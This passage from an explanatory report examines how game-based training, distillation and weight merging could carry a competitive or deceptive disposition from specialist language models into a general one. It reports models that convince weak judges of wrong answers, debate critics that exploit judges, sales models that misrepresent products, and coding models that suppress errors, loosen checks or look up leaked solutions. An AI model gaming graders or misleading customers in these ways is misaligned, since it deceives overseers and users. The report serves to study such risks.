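where A₂ is the other player's advantage, c is a positive constant and H is the sum of the player's own recent advantages, with older rounds counting for less. When the player has been doing well, it gets extra credit for moves that help the other. When it has been doing badly, it gets credit for moves that hurt the other. Most runs produced models that cooperated with cooperators and retaliated against greedy players, though two of eight became greedy. All of these tests took place inside the games.

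### Contests that led to more openness or accuracy

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games, in which one side wins by concealing who it is. The model was trained first on winning play by other models and then by reinforcement learning on wins and losses. Its win rate against the larger Gemma-3-27B rose from 33% to 81% in those games and from 39% to 54% in three new ones, although a second run lost its gains on the new games. The trained model shared private information more openly, checked claims against public evidence and coordinated its votes, even though hidden-role games might be expected to teach deception.

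The two roles also generalised differently. During the reinforcement learning stage, the model got better at hiding from Gemma, its training opponent, but not from a model it had not trained against (it won 37.5% of those games before and after). It got better at finding the hidden player against both. Its deception skills apparently depended on Gemma's weaknesses, while its detection skills were more general. However, the side with nothing to hide benefits from being open, so its openness isn't proof of an honest disposition.

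Models may be able to learn detection without competing. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, got unstable results from rewarding wins alone. But when they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for naming each player's hidden team from game transcripts, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the clearest case of competition reducing misbehaviour. The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Trained alone, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model played both solver and critic, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared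 with 72.6% for the model trained alone, and then stayed high.

In the sales task, a rival seller tries to please the same buyer and never mentions the first pitch's errors, whereas a critic earns its reward by exposing errors. Without a word limit, however, the critic learned to cheat, winning almost every debate with long critiques that swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports strong safety gains from a contest between attacker and defender, where a classifier provides the reward. The effect of competition on honesty therefore depends heavily on which behavior wins and on whether anyone has a reason to expose a lie.

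### What a test outside the contest needs

Such a test could be simple for the models in the sales experiment. The model is given a product description, and a customer asks whether the watch case is made of silicone. There is no rival pitch and no vote. A false answer would help the seller in some conversations and make no difference in others. Each conversation should start afresh, so that any change in the model's answers comes from its weights.

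The best control would be the same model fine-tuned on an equal number of its own drafts, chosen at random rather than by the audience. Repeating both kinds of training several times would show how much the results vary by chance. The tester should also ask the model separately what the description says about the material. A model that answers correctly but tells the customer something else is being dishonest, while one that answers incorrectly may just be confused.

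If the audience-trained model gave more dishonest answers than the control, mostly when dishonesty helped the seller, that would be good evidence of a competitive disposition. If it exaggerated only when writing pitches, a developer might still be able to contain the problem by leaving pitches out of the generalist's training data.

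## DeepSeek-V3.2: specialists write the training data for the general model

If a specialist's bad habits showed only in certain kinds of text, a developer could keep that text out of the generalist's training data. This is simplest in off-policy distillation, because the developer chooses which of the specialists' answers, known as synthetic data, the generalist learns from. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a large model that DeepSeek built with this method. It mentions no specialist that trained against an opponent, so it shows how a competitive disposition would have to reach the generalist but gives no example of this happening.

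### One prompt on its way to the generalist

DeepSeek's specialists cover writing, general question answering and six other domains: mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. In an agentic task, the model works through many steps with tools such as a search engine. Every domain has a thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before it answers, and a non-thinking mode. Different models write the training data for each mode.

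One of DeepSeek's sample tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check, so a program can grade the answers. DeepSeek had an AI agent build 1,827 environments of this kind, each with its own tools and checking program.

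A prompt like this would first be used to train the specialist for agentic tasks. The specialist looks up hotels and prices and submits a plan, which passes or fails, and GRPO makes the passing attempts more likely. After training on many such tasks, the specialist writes answers for the generalist's training set.

Next, the developer has to choose which answers to keep. *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not explain how, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rejection sampling, in which the developer generates many answers and keeps only the good ones. For DeepSeek-R1, the developer kept about 600,000 reasoning examples with correct answers, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). For the trip, the developer would presumably keep plans that pass the check.

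DeepSeek then fine-tunes the student on the chosen answers, including the reasoning and the tool calls. Finally, it trains the student with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, mixing reasoning, agentic tasks and alignment in a single stage to avoid forgetting. In this stage, the student plans the trip itself and the program grades the result, with adjustments for length and for keeping to one language. When no program can check the answer, a language model grades it against criteria written for that prompt.

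DeepSeek reports that the distilled model performed only slightly worse than the specialists and that the mixed stage effectively closed the gap. It gives no scores for the specialists, so the size of the gap in each domain is unknown. Still, if text alone can pass on nearly all of a specialist's skill, it could plausibly pass on other things too.

### The alignment data

Alignment data are examples meant to make a model behave as people want. In V3.2, specialists write some of the examples for fine-tuning, and the mixed stage also includes alignment. DeepSeek doesn't specify what the examples contain or which specialists wrote them.

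Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives more detail about a similar pipeline. One of its three specialists was trained for helpfulness and safety, and the fine-tuning data had this composition:

| Kind of data | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| STEM and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic tasks | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

The helpfulness and safety answers are much shorter, so they make up a third of the examples but very little of the text. Microsoft AI found that this did not harm helpfulness or safety. But its other specialists had not trained against opponents, and the result might not hold if one of them had learned to deceive.

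### GLM-4.5: three experts and a different final stage

*GLM-4.5* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes an earlier version of the same approach. The team trained three specialists, one each for reasoning, agentic tasks and general chat. It then fine-tuned the base model on millions of examples from the specialists, some with written-out reasoning and some without, so that the generalist could answer either way.

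The team is more specific than DeepSeek about how it filtered the answers:

- It removed answers that were repetitive, too short, cut off or badly formatted.
- It checked correctness where a question had an objective answer.
- It used reward models, which are models trained to score answers, to filter responses to subjective questions.
- For tasks with tools, it checked that the expert used them properly and reached the expected end state.

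None of these filters specifically targets dishonesty, though a reward model might give dishonest answers lower scores. The team also selected prompts for difficulty. Dropping the half of the prompts with the shortest responses improved results in mathematics and science by 2% to 4%, and generating four answers to each of the remaining hard prompts added another 1% to 2%.

In its final stage, DeepSeek trains reasoning, agentic tasks and alignment together, whereas GLM-4.5 ends with general reinforcement learning aimed at overall quality, instruction following, tool use and rare faults. The broadest part of this training uses about 5,000 prompts and draws on human judgements of safety and factual correctness, among other things. At this stage, the GLM-4.5 team also trained more experts for long tool-using conversations and distilled them into the main model.

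GLM-4.5 averaged 89.9 on SafetyBench, about the same as GPT-4.1. But SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model that selects the ethical answer can still mislead a customer.

### Reading, filtering and rewriting

The big advantage of this route is that the specialists' weights never enter the generalist. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that R1's main fine-tuning started afresh from the base model. GLM-4.5's did too. The generalist learns from the specialists only through text, which the developer can read, filter and rewrite before using it for training.

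The other routes offer less control. Developers can't read merged weights as they would a document. In on-policy distillation, they can read the student's answers, but they would struggle to tell from the specialist's token probabilities what habit the student is learning.

DeepSeek used this control when it built V3. An internal version of R1 wrote accurate answers, but they were too long and badly formatted. DeepSeek trained an expert on both R1's answers and more conventional ones, then used reinforcement learning to combine R1's reflection and checking with a clearer style. It trained the final model on selected answers from the expert rather than R1's originals.

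Those faults were easy to see, however. Nobody can read millions of long answers, so in practice programs and other models do most of the checking, and they catch only the kinds of faults the developer specified. Microsoft AI notes that developers who reuse answers from reinforcement learning can filter out those that show reward hacking. But when it combined its specialists, it filtered the STEM and agentic answers only lightly, to remove degenerate reasoning.

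### Exposure bias

The main technical cost is that the student practises on situations the specialist reached, not on those it will reach itself. This mismatch is called exposure bias. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of a specialist's answer, fine-tuning lowers

SFT loss = −Σ ln S(wₜ | prompt, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where S is the student's probability for the next token. The earlier tokens always come from the specialist. When a customer uses the model, they come from the student, mistakes included.

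Small errors can add up over a long task. Suppose that at each step the student has a 1% chance of making a mistake that leads to a situation absent from the specialist's answers. The chance that it has avoided such a mistake after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and 5% after 300. In the trip task, the student might use a restaurant on day one that it needs on day two. If the specialist rarely did this, the training data contain few examples of how to recover.

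Real models recover from many mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the problem. DeepSeek's small gap suggests the effect was modest, and Microsoft AI found that about a million reasoning examples were enough for a student to match its teacher. The mixed stage also helps, because the student then learns from its own mistakes. Even so, *DeepSeek-V4* and *GLM-5* (2026) both finish training with on-policy distillation.

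Exposure bias could also affect honesty, although this is an inference. If the developer keeps only successful answers, the training data contains few examples of a model reporting that it couldn't find a valid plan. The student is then barely trained to report failure when it can't solve a problem that the specialist could.

### Where a disposition could enter

None of these reports tests whether a competitive disposition passes from specialist to generalist, so the points where it could enter the generalist are also inferred from how the method works.

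The most obvious way for a specialist's flaws to reach the general model is through the content of its answers. Suppose the trip checker treats a restaurant with no listed price as free. The specialist could learn to pick such restaurants, and its plans would pass even if the meals exceeded the budget. If the developer then uses the same checker to select training answers, those plans will pass again because of the same flaw. A specialist trained to win sales could likewise invent product features in its answers, which a check on grammar and format would miss.

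Checking only final answers also leaves the reasoning unexamined. Microsoft AI found that including reasoning with wrong final answers in the training data worked about as well as training on successful reasoning alone. This suggests that student models learn an approach to problems as much as they learn correct answers. If that approach includes looking for someone to exploit, keeping only the examples with correct answers won't remove it.

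The choice of answers can make matters worse even if the specialist is mostly honest. Suppose 2% of its answers contain a lie, and a judge accepts 80% of those but only 50% of the honest ones because the lies are more persuasive. Lies then make up

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.5) = 3.2%

of the training data. A filter that removed 90% of the lies and kept all the honest answers would bring the share down to 0.2%. There is some evidence for the harmful version: misrepresentation rose in El and Zou's sales task, where a simulated audience chose the training examples. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI select by correctness where they can, which is much safer, but GLM-4.5 needed reward models for subjective questions.

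The last possible entry point is subliminal learning, which works through statistical patterns in the text that a person reading the answers would not notice. V3.2's specialists all started from the same base checkpoint. If the student did too, a developer couldn't rule out subliminal learning just by finding the text harmless.

### What the mixed stage could change

The mixed stage could weaken an inherited disposition by rewarding honest answers over dishonest ones, but flawed grading could strengthen it. If the trip checker still counts unpriced restaurants as free, the student earns reward for the same trick the specialist used. Graders of open-ended answers can fail too. In an audit by Microsoft AI, 87.8% of the responses that broke its safety policy scored 3 or more on its reward model, and the correlation between the model's safety score and compliance was only 0.29. Training on such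 a score alone would reinforce some of the behaviour the developer meant to remove.

DeepSeek's version of GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model. If the reference is the freshly distilled student, as is common, the penalty would tend to preserve that student's disposition. DeepSeek found that weakening or dropping the penalty can help in mathematics, so the strength of this effect probably varies by domain.

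Rare behaviour is hard to train away because the model has to produce it before a grader can penalize it. If a student lies in 0.5% of its answers, only about 8% of groups of 16 answers will contain a lie. The GLM-4.5 team had this problem with faults such as mixed languages and excessive repetition, which often appeared in less than 1% of outputs, so it trained on prompts that were highly likely to trigger them. A developer could do the same for a competitive disposition, but would first have to find prompts that trigger it. Ordinary mathematics and coding questions might never do so, because the grader is the only one the model could deceive.

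## MiMo and DeepSeek-V4: specialists score the general model's own answers

A student that learns from a specialist's finished answers gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this, because the student writes the answers and the specialist only scores them. However, the developer can no longer read and filter what the specialists teach. The multi-teacher version, MOPD, first appeared in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). In June 2026, Ma and colleagues compared it with the main alternatives.

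### From prompt to update

MOPD starts with ordinary fine-tuning on a broad set of examples. The student and all the specialists start from the resulting checkpoint. Separate teams then train the specialists in parallel, each with reinforcement learning in one domain. Finally, the developer freezes the specialists and trains the student on prompts from every domain.

Suppose one of these prompts asks for a repair to a faulty program. The student writes a complete answer, and the training software records the probability the student gave each token. The prompt is labeled "software engineering", so the software sends the answer to the specialist for that domain. The specialist processes the answer in a single pass, without writing any text, and computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.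 Ma and colleagues did this for 2,048 prompts at a time, with one answer per prompt, and then had the updated student write new answers. The specialists scored some answers while the student was still writing others, so scoring added almost nothing to the running time.

As before, T(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and S(x) is the student's. The quantity that training lowers is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over every position in the student's answers:

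loss = average of Σ S(x) · ln( S(x) / T(x) )

The sum covers every possible token, which makes it expensive to compute. The simplest version of MOPD uses only the token that the student actually wrote and gives it the advantage

A = ln( T(x) / S(x) )

Suppose the student, while repairing the program, generates a token that begins an input check. The student assigned this token a probability of 0.20 and the specialist assigns it 0.40, so the advantage is ln 2, or +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. Later the student generates a token that begins a few lines that would hide the error. The student assigned this token 0.30 and the specialist assigns it 0.03, so the advantage is ln 0.1, or −2.30, and training makes the token much less likely. Ma and colleagues limit the advantage to between −5 and +5 so that a single token cannot dominate an update.

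Nobody runs the repaired program in this example. If the specialist had learned to hide errors, the signs of its scores could be reversed. In audits for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), coding models under pressure to pass tests did increasingly suppress errors and loosen their validation checks. There is also evidence that on-policy distillation can pass on broader misalignment.

For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi by default adds a grade for the whole answer:

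new A = ln( T(x) / S(x) ) + α · A(outcome)

A(outcome) can come from GRPO. In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 answers were right, each wrong answer got −0.58. If α is 1, for illustration, a token that gets +0.69 from a cheating specialist would still get 0.69 − 0.58 = +0.11 in a wrong answer. The grade weakens the specialist's influence here but doesn't reverse it. If the checker wrongly marks the cheating answer as right, the token gets 0.69 + 1.73 = +2.42. The extra grade is therefore most useful when it comes from a different checker than the one used to train the specialist.

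### How the routes compare

Ma and colleagues ran all the routes on Qwen3-30B-A3B from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. Some domains leave more room for improvement than others, so they put the results on a common scale:

normalised score = (method − start) / (specialist − start)

In software engineering, the starting checkpoint solved 35.8% of the tasks, the specialist 51.2% and the MOPD student 50.4%. The student therefore acquired 95% of the specialist's gain ((50.4 − 35.8) / (51.2 − 35.8) = 0.95).

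| Route | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Adding task vectors (task arithmetic) | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
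| Averaging weights | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

MOPD had the highest average and the most even results. Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers did worst in software engineering, where one task can take up to 50 turns. This fits the idea that small errors add up when a student model has trained only on a specialist's steps.

The lead over joint training is small, however. In mathematics, the two students' average accuracies were 58.4% and 58.2%. In software engineering, the 1.6-point gap is eight tasks out of 500, with one attempt at each. A rerun could plausibly change the order of the top methods, but plain averaging would probably still do poorly.

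MOPD also needed fewer answers than joint training. It matched the specialists after about 25,000 answers in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, whereas joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But each specialist had first trained on 150,000 to 175,000 answers, so MOPD reduces the total only for a developer who already has the specialists.

The process can also run in rounds. Ma and colleagues used the finished student as the starting point for new specialists in mathematics and instruction following, then distilled those. The student's score rose from 0.937 to 0.986. If a student had learned an undesirable behavior in the first round, all the new specialists would start with it, and none would be likely to correct it when scoring the next student.

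### MiMo-V2-Flash

Xiaomi used the same method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. The table shows its scores in percent. The IFBench figures are from Ma and colleagues, who report on the same model. "Itself" means the best teacher was an earlier version of the student.

| Benchmark | Before MOPD | Best teacher | After MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
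| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | itself | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | itself | 86.2 |

The student matched or slightly beat its teachers in mathematics and coding, but in web search it acquired less than a third of the teacher's gain. No specialist was better than the student in either Arena-Hard category, yet the student's score rose by about four points in one and fell by about as much in the other. Some of this may be noise, but it suggests that a competitive specialist can also change the student's behaviour outside the specialist's domain.

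Xiaomi's in-house specialist models also wrote the answers used in MiMo-V2-Flash's initial fine-tuning, so the model went through off-policy distillation before MOPD began. A developer worried about one specialist would have to check both stages.

### Why teachers from the same starting point work better

To test whether a stronger teacher produces a stronger student, Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics but did not descend from the student's starting checkpoint. They kept the other two specialists, the prompts and the settings the same.

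They ran the test with two versions of the loss. One scores only the token that the student wrote. The other compares probabilities for the 64 tokens that the teacher finds most likely at each position:

top-64 loss = Σ [ S(x) · ln( S(x) / T(x) ) − S(x) + T(x) ]

The last two terms correct for the tokens left out. Without them, a student could lower the loss just by moving probability away from the 64 tokens. If the teacher gives a token 0.40 and the student gives it 0.20, the first term alone is −0.14, below the 0 it would be if they agreed. The last two terms raise this to +0.06, so the loss is again lowest when the two agree.

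The accuracies below are averages over each domain's benchmarks:

| Mathematics teacher | Loss | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-origin specialist | Written token | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 0.937 |
| Same-origin specialist | Top 64 | 58.3 | 84.5 | 50.2 | 0.909 |
| Larger outside model | Written token | 48.6 | 86.6 | 50.6 | 0.600 |
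| Larger outside model | Top 64 | 0.7 | 81.0 | 51.2 | −1.190 |

The student started at 50.0% in mathematics. Training with the stronger teacher lowered that score slightly in one version and destroyed the student's mathematical ability in the other, where training collapsed around step 18.

This is because a same-origin specialist keeps most of the student's phrasing and differs mainly in what it learned from its own training. An outside teacher may follow the same mathematical steps as the student but give "Therefore" a higher probability where the student writes "So". The student's word then gets a negative advantage for no mathematical reason. The reverse KL per token began at about 0.19 with the outside teacher and 0.04 with the same-origin one. According to Ma and colleagues, most of the outside teacher's feedback was negative, which narrowed the student's range of choices without improving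 its mathematics.

The outside model differed in both size and ancestry, so this single test can't fully separate their effects. The same-origin requirement matters for safety as well as stability. A shared starting point makes MOPD reliable, but it is also a condition for subliminal learning, so hidden traits pass most easily in this setup.

The table also suggests that a bad teacher's influence can stay close to its own domain. The failing teacher ruined the model's mathematics, but software engineering scores stayed between 50% and 51% in all four runs, and instruction following dropped noticeably only in the run that collapsed. However, these are losses of skill, which show up in the domain where the skill is needed. A tendency to deceive could appear in any conversation, and benchmarks like these would not detect it.

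### DeepSeek-V4: more teachers and the full distribution

DeepSeek applied the idea on a larger scale, with more than ten teachers and a student of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each specialist went through fine-tuning and then GRPO in its own domain. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, by varying the penalty for long answers. Its loss is a weighted sum over the specialists:

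loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ specialist i)

The weight wᵢ reflects how important a specialist is, and the student learns from the one relevant to the task.

The main technical difference is that DeepSeek uses the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* justifies this by saying that scoring only the written token produces noisy updates and often makes training unstable, and that the full distribution passes on the teacher's knowledge more faithfully.

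The poker example shows where the noise comes from. Suppose the student raises on a worthless hand 10% of the time and the teacher 0.1% of the time. If the software scores only the written token, it records −4.6 when the student raises and +0.10 when it doesn't, so it has to average over many hands to estimate the divergence of 0.37. If it compares the full distributions, it gets 0.37 from every hand.

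DeepSeek saves the internal state from each teacher's last layer and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them. This state is much smaller than the 100,000 probabilities for each token, which would take far too much memory to store for every answer. DeepSeek also sorts the answers by teacher, so that it can load the part that computes the probabilities for one teacher at a time.

Ma and colleagues did not find the simpler loss unstable with same-origin teachers, and their top-64 version was no better. DeepSeek had more teachers and much longer texts, which may explain the difference. If the teacher has a bad habit that is rare in the student, such as raising on bad hands, comparing full distributions captures the gap even in hands where the student folds. The resulting push toward raising is small while the student's own probability of raising is tiny, but it no longer depends on the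 student happening to raise.

The specialists' training raises another concern. For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek has the model grade answers against written criteria, and it trains the same network to answer and to grade. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring very robust. But if a specialist began to grade its own persuasive but false answers more leniently, there would be no independent grader to catch it during this training, and the specialist would then score the student in the final stage.

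Besides Zhipu AI with GLM-5, NVIDIA has used MOPD for Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to *Beyond Teacher Assignment*.

### Studies that rank the routes differently

Two later studies got much weaker results from plain MOPD. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) used SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, with specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* covers the same three domains in Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. The table shows what share of the specialists' combined gain each route recovered. The percentages for Qwen3.5-9B are calculated from its published scores, and a dash means there is no directly comparable figure.

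| Route | Ma and colleagues, 30B | Gao and colleagues, 3B | *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MOPD | 94% | 36% | 27% |
| MOPD with rebalanced teachers | – | 83% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 82% | – | 120% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% | 72% | 74% |
| Averaging weights | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 88% | 49% | – |

Task arithmetic, a merging method, gives the steadiest results of any good method here, although Ma and colleagues call merging unreliable. Plain MOPD varies the most, probably in part because training was short. The main Qwen3.5 runs had only 80 updates, and doubling that raised plain MOPD at 9B from 27% to about half of the available gain. The fine-tuned student used different amounts of data and compute, so its lead can't be credited to the method alone.

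In the Qwen3.5 models, plain MOPD with three teachers never beat a student of the best single teacher. The MOPD student averaged 58.4 against 58.5 at 9B, and 26.6 against 28.8 at 2B. Gao and colleagues trained three separate students, one per specialist, and together these recovered 88% of the gain, so the losses came from combining the teachers rather than from the specialists themselves.

Both studies trace the problem to an imbalance between teachers, but in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues argue that instruction following had too little influence. It made up a fifth of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 in mathematics and coding. They give each instruction-following token about 33 times its normal weight, then shift training towards the domains where the student is still furthest from its teacher. They also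 recompute the student's probabilities before each update, because several updates use the same batch of answers and the old values soon go out of date.

In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, instruction following had far too much influence. It also supplied about 1% of the tokens, but for the untrained 4B student it produced 94% of the combined update. One cause is that this training averages within each answer first, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. But even with an average over all tokens the figure would have been 88%, so this specialist's feedback was also unusually strong. The remedy is to multiply each domain's advantages by

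w = (spread of all feedback) / (spread of this domain's feedback)

with w limited to between 0.25 and 4. Turning down instruction following alone achieved most of the improvement at the two smaller sizes.

A competitive specialist's share of the tokens is thus no better than its share of the prompts as a measure of its influence. Its share of the update would be a better measure. The same multiplier could also limit a specialist that the developer distrusts, although it would weaken the useful skill along with everything else.

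Gao and colleagues also checked whether the three specialist teachers contradicted each other by having them score the same tokens. The highest and lowest probabilities differed by a factor of more than 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens. Removing the tokens with the most disagreement made the student slightly worse, so some of them probably carried specialist knowledge. A disposition such as honesty could also depend on a small share of tokens. When a customer asks what a watch case is made of, a single token may determine whether the model invents a material or admits that the description doesn't say. Near-total agreement across tokens is therefore weak evidence that two specialists are equally honest.

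### When a teacher rewards what it would not write

Checking a specialist's own answers before using it as a teacher can miss problems that appear in the student after distillation. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B to teach the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When the teacher answered mathematics problems itself, 2.1% of its answers reached the length limit and none were severely repetitive. After distillation, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the limit and 38% were severely repetitive.

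The training loss settled normally, and the student increasingly favoured the answers that the teacher scored highly. But when Cui and colleagues ranked the student's answers by the teacher's score before any training, the highest-ranked ones tended to be overlong and repetitive. This is probably because repeated text is easy to predict, so a teacher assigns it high probability once it has started, even if the teacher would never have started it.

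Ignoring answers that hit the length limit raised the student's average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%. Fine-tuning the student before distillation prevented the collapse entirely and raised accuracy to 16.4%, because the fine-tuned student rarely wrote repetitive answers. This failure is less likely in MOPD, which fine-tunes the student first and uses teachers that share the student's origin. The experiments also covered only small models and mathematics.

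A specialist might never lie in its own answers and yet score a lie highly once the student has begun one. To find out, a tester would have to give the specialist both honest and dishonest answers from the student and compare the scores.

Cui and colleagues also studied a successful pair in which a same-origin teacher raised the student's accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%. Given up to 1,024 attempts at a problem, the untrained student could solve everything that the trained one could, so distillation had made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. If distillation affects dispositions the same way, a dishonest specialist would have little to amplify in a student that never fabricates. But few students never fabricate. El and Zou's untrained models, for example, already misrepresented products in about 1% to 2% of their sales pitches.

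The specialist's training method also matters. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIN4MERGE*, trained pairs of teachers from Qwen3.5-9B, one with reinforcement learning and one with SFT. On smartphone tasks the two teachers had similar success rates, 23.4% and 22.8%, but the reinforcement-learning teacher's student reached 24.2%, while the SFT teacher's student reached 19.9% and acquired only 44% of its teacher's gain. With three teachers at once, the student of the reinforcement-learning teachers still did better, but only by 60.0% to 59.0%.

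The weights of the teachers trained with reinforcement learning had moved less from the shared starting point, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this makes such teachers easier to learn from. MiMo-V2-Flash fits the pattern, since its disappointing web-search result came from a teacher trained with SFT. A specialist trained by self-play would also be trained with reinforcement learning, so its skill should transfer well. It is an open question whether its disposition would transfer equally well.

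### MiMo-V2.6: one large run first, distillation afterwards

Xiaomi has since changed the order. For MiMo-V2.6, it first trains on many domains together in one large reinforcement learning run, then uses distillation to add abilities from teachers trained for particular tasks. About 68% of the tasks in that run are coding, and the rest include general tool use, visual design and cybersecurity. The run cost $2.6 million for the larger Pro model and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash model.

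Most of the coding ability seems to come from the first stage. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, Pro rose from 58.4% to 72.6% during reinforcement learning, and Flash rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. In the final evaluation, Pro scored 71.9% and Flash scored 67.9%.

Xiaomi now uses distillation more narrowly, for work that is hard to grade automatically, such as long game-development projects and scientific research. It trains some of the teachers with SFT on synthetic demonstrations. On a long task, the student can reach situations that such a teacher has never encountered, where the teacher's scores may be unreliable. The new method, MOPD2, therefore starts the student partway through a demonstration or a teacher's attempt. The student writes only the next turn, which the teacher then scores. This keeps the student close to situations the teacher is familiar with, but gives it less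 practice in recovering from its own earlier mistakes.

The new order weakens the confinement argument. When one model trains on all the main domains together, a competitive task among them would shape the general model directly. To confine competition, a developer would have to leave competitive tasks out of that large run and use them to train a separate teacher for the later stage.

Part of Xiaomi's coding reward already resembles a contest. For many tasks, a grading agent ranks the model's attempts that pass the tests, and higher-ranked attempts receive more of the credit. El and Zou's sales training had a similar design but very different results. Xiaomi found that coding models trained with the ranking wrote smaller, more precise changes, while models trained without it suppressed errors. The results probably differed because Xiaomi's grader can inspect the code and run tests, whereas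 El and Zou's audience could not check claims.

### What the developers tested besides capability

Ma and colleagues tested only capabilities: mathematics, coding, instruction following, software engineering and tool use. DeepSeek evaluated V4 on standard benchmarks and on Chinese writing, search, office work and coding. One of the teachers for MiMo-V2-Flash specialised in safety, but Xiaomi's comparison of the student with its teachers has no safety score. It is therefore unclear whether the student learned even the safety specialist's intended behaviour.

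The exception is reward hacking. While training MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi noticed that some software tasks still contained a later version of the code that included the solution. In an experiment with Qwen3-32B, attempts to look up this solution became more common as training went on. Xiaomi removed the flaw from its own tasks and repeatedly checked that its model was not exploiting it.

The precautions for MiMo-V2.6 go further. Before training, an AI agent searches the coding tasks for ways to cheat, and Xiaomi fixes the tasks until the agent finds no more. During training, the grader gives no reward to attempts it confirms as cheating, which stayed below 2% of the total. These checks make the specialists safer teachers by addressing cheating before distillation. But the checks target shortcuts in coding tasks, and a model that avoids those could still mislead a customer.

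The experiment with the outside mathematics teacher could be adapted to test for a competitive disposition. Ma and colleagues replaced one specialist and held everything else constant. A similar experiment could swap two same-origin mathematics specialists of equal ability, one trained on ordinary problems and the other partly by self-play on games. If the resulting students differed in how often they told simple lies outside any game, the competitive training would be the most likely cause.

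## Command A: averaging the weights of specialist models

Unlike distillation, checkpoint merging involves no further training. The developer has no specialist answers to read or filter, but can set each specialist's exact share of the average. This would help limit the effects of competitive training on the merged model if reducing a specialist's share also reduced its unwanted behaviors.

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a 111-billion-parameter model for business customers that the Canadian company built largely by merging.

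### Six experts, merged twice

Cohere first fine-tuned a pretrained model to follow instructions. It then used SFT to train six specialists, which it calls experts, from this model. The experts covered code, mathematics, safety, multilingual use, long texts and retrieval-augmented generation (answering questions from documents that the model looks up). Cohere then averaged the six experts' weights into one model, known as a soup.

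The company then trained six new experts, each starting from the soup. This time the training method depended on the domain. Training for code and mathematics used rewards that a program could check, while training for safety and multilingual use relied on pairs of better and worse answers. The company averaged these six experts as well, then trained the result one final time.

Cohere does not describe training any expert against an opponent. The closest it comes is SRPO, a preference method that trains a model both to improve a given answer and to write answers that need no improvement. Cohere used SRPO on the shared starting model and again in the final round of training.

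### The arithmetic of a merge

If τ₁ to τₙ are the specialists' task vectors and λ₁ to λₙ are the shares that the developer gives them, then

merged weights = starting weights + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Cohere averages complete weights, with shares that add up to 1. Because all the experts in a round have the same start, this comes to the same thing:

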